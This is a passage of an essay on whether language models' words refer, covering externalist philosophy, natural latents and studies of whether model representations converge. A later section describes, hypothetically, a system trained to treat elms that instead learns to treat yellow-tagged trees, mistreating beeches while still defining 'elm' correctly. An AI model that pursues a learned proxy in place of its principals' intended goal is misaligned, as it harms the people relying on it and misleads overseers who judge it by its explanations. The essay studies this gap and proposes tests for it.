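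Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on that sentence got the name from the same people, so its input was a word with a history, not just a shape. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models' words refer depends on whether a model belongs to a community that uses the words, and they leave that question open.

One objection is based on Kripke's view that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be slight enough for a small child to have, and that it is unclear whether a model could have it.

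Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone does not determine what it refers to, even when people use it. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as surely as to H2O, and something else must explain why the word names the compound. Deferring to chemists does not help much, because what they mean by "water" varies with the experiment. This is the qua problem again, and Ostertag is right that a word's history does not solve it. But the problem is as serious for Luke as for a model, and human text contains plenty of evidence that people drink water and breathe oxygen. Ostertag accepts that if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference, nothing in principle stops their words from referring.

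Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more skeptical in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They say that only the speaker's intention settles whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think models lack such intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in either case. That reason is weak because the vector is the same only at the first step. The network then adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

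In a better argument, they imagine a community whose sentences have the same grammar and statistics as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on this community's text would be identical to one trained on ours, so it cannot be responding to what the sentences mean. An externalist, who thinks reference depends on things outside the speaker's head, can accept all this. Putnam's woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth were also alike inside, and he concluded that their words differed in reference because the liquids around them were different.

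The argument is a bigger problem for Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they argue that a model's words can refer derivatively, through a causal chain back to the text it learned from, much as a photocopied book still means what its author wrote. Part of their case is that a model is sensitive to whether people can understand a text, but the example of the imaginary community suggests that it is sensitive only to statistics. The argument is also a problem for the view that meaning lies in the relations between concepts, which a model could learn from text alone, because a pattern of relations can fit many different things, as Newman's objection to Russell showed.

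*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

This debate matters less when a person writes the goal. The user wrote the instruction about the elms, so its words refer as any person's words do, even if everything the model writes is meaningless. The debate matters more when a system breaks the task into parts and writes instructions for other systems, because no person chose those words. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, such an instruction has only the meaning that a human reader would give it.

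Models may also affect the usage that reference depends on. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's practices change once people start reading what models write. If "elm" names whatever people generally call elms, and models write much of what people read about trees, a model could help change what "elm" means in its own instructions.

### When two learners must share a concept

A person can use the word "elm" to refer to elms without being able to pick one out, but a system that has to treat elms needs some way of telling which trees they are. It would be reassuring to know that any good learner must end up with roughly our concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that variables of a certain kind, which they call natural latents, can be translated. The temperature of the air in a room is one example.

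Another of their examples, a coin, shows why the theorem's two conditions matter and how much error they allow. Carol has a coin that may be biased. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Once the bias is known, neither batch gives any further information about the other. Carol can tell the favoured side from either batch, and the two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair.

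A second learner might think about the coin differently, perhaps in terms of where its weight lies. If that learner's variable also explains everything the batches share, it must carry the information about the favoured side, because there is no other way for that information to be in both batches. The guarantee weakens only slightly when the batches can disagree. If all biases are equally likely at the start, someone who has seen one batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the favoured side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the favoured side.

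Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind will settle on natural latents without being told to. A natural latent is the least information a learner can store and still explain how two parts of the world are connected, so a learner with limited memory has a reason to store just that. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

Natural latents do not always exist, either. The heights of fathers and sons are related, but no informative quantity can be worked out separately from each, so two learners might explain the resemblance with variables that do not translate into each other. "Elm" probably does name a natural latent, since a tree's leaves and its seeds each show its species. A word such as "disease" may not, because its boundary depends partly on what people value.

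### Whether trained models converge

Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are normal in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what it might name. For AI systems, they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. A representation here is the set of numbers a network produces for an input, such as a picture or a sentence. Researchers compare two models by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

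*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Gröger and colleagues are more cautious in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that a model's scores can be inflated by its size and by the way researchers combine results from different layers of the network. If a researcher reports the best match between any two layers, for instance, a model with more layers has more chances to score well by luck.

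Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the scores that shuffled data would produce. After the correction, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting a score chosen as the best across layers can itself make the overall trend disappear, so the models may still be converging.

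Agreement about which words are neighbours may not be enough for a goal. Two systems could both place "elm" next to "beech" and "ash" and still disagree about which borderline trees are elms, and those are the trees a new classification would affect.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On one measure of overall similarity, models with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design rather than from what they have learned. The result shows that a high score is poor evidence of shared concepts. It doesn't show that learning drives concepts apart, because models that learn the same concepts may still represent them differently. A more telling finding is that the trained models' representations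 were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. A model that groups topics reliably but not synonyms might place "elm" nearer to "beech" than to "Ulmus", the botanists' name for elms. A system that follows instructions about elms needs to treat "elm" and "Ulmus" as synonyms. Four models are too few to support a general claim.

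Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, two models could have identical states that respond to grass, and researchers might label those states "cow".

### Understanding a word and pursuing what it names

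Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Most of the model's information about elms comes from the text. The later training has more influence on how it acts on instructions, and its actions may not match that information.

Developers might train a system to look after elms in towns where the council has put a yellow tag on every elm and no other tree, and reward it whenever it treats a tagged tree. The system might learn to treat elms or to treat trees with yellow tags. It would earn the same reward either way because the training examples, like the wedding ring, belong to more than one kind.

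If a system told to treat elms has learned to treat tagged trees, it will make mistakes in a town that tags its beeches. It might still define "elm" correctly and, if shown a tree it had just treated, identify it as a beech. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, its word "elm" would refer to elms throughout. A thermostat, by contrast, tracks the temperature of a room but has no words.

Asking a system what "elm" means is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do when told to treat elms. The developers would learn more by moving some of the tags and seeing which trees it treats.

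### Changing the classification and keeping the instruction

A scientific discovery could create the same gap in a system that had been working well. The system might accept a new classification when asked about it but continue to act on the old one. To test this directly, researchers could give a system an instruction, revise the classification of the things the instruction mentions without changing the instruction itself, and observe what the system does. A short search of the research literature found no such experiment.

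The closest study is *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), in which researchers gave a model a new definition of a word and later a sentence that supported or conflicted with it. The redefinition strongly affected the model's predictions of how a text would continue. The later sentence had little effect by itself but could change how much the redefinition affected those predictions, so the new meaning remained open to revision. The study tested prediction, which is not the same as carrying out a task. The researchers also stated the new meaning outright, whereas chemists who analyse a substance report its composition and may leave people to argue about what the word means.

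Experimenters would need an invented word, say "velsite" for a green mineral in a museum, because a model's training data will include what scientists learned about phlogiston and jade. They could tell a system to keep the museum's velsite dry, and later give it a report on the specimens. In one version of the report, all the specimens would share a single structure; in another, they would be two different minerals; and in a third, they would be mixtures of other minerals, as andrewsite was. The experimenters would record which drawers the system kept dry and, separately, what it said "velsite" referred to.

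A system that said there was no such thing as velsite and let the drawers get damp would be acting on a descriptive theory of reference. If it said the same but kept them dry, it would be following either the samples or the curator's evident wishes. To find out which, the experimenters could tell some systems the reason for the instruction, as a judge may consider a statute's purpose. A curator who wanted to display the green stones would want them dry in all three versions, but one who wanted to study velsite as a distinct mineral would have no use for the mixtures.
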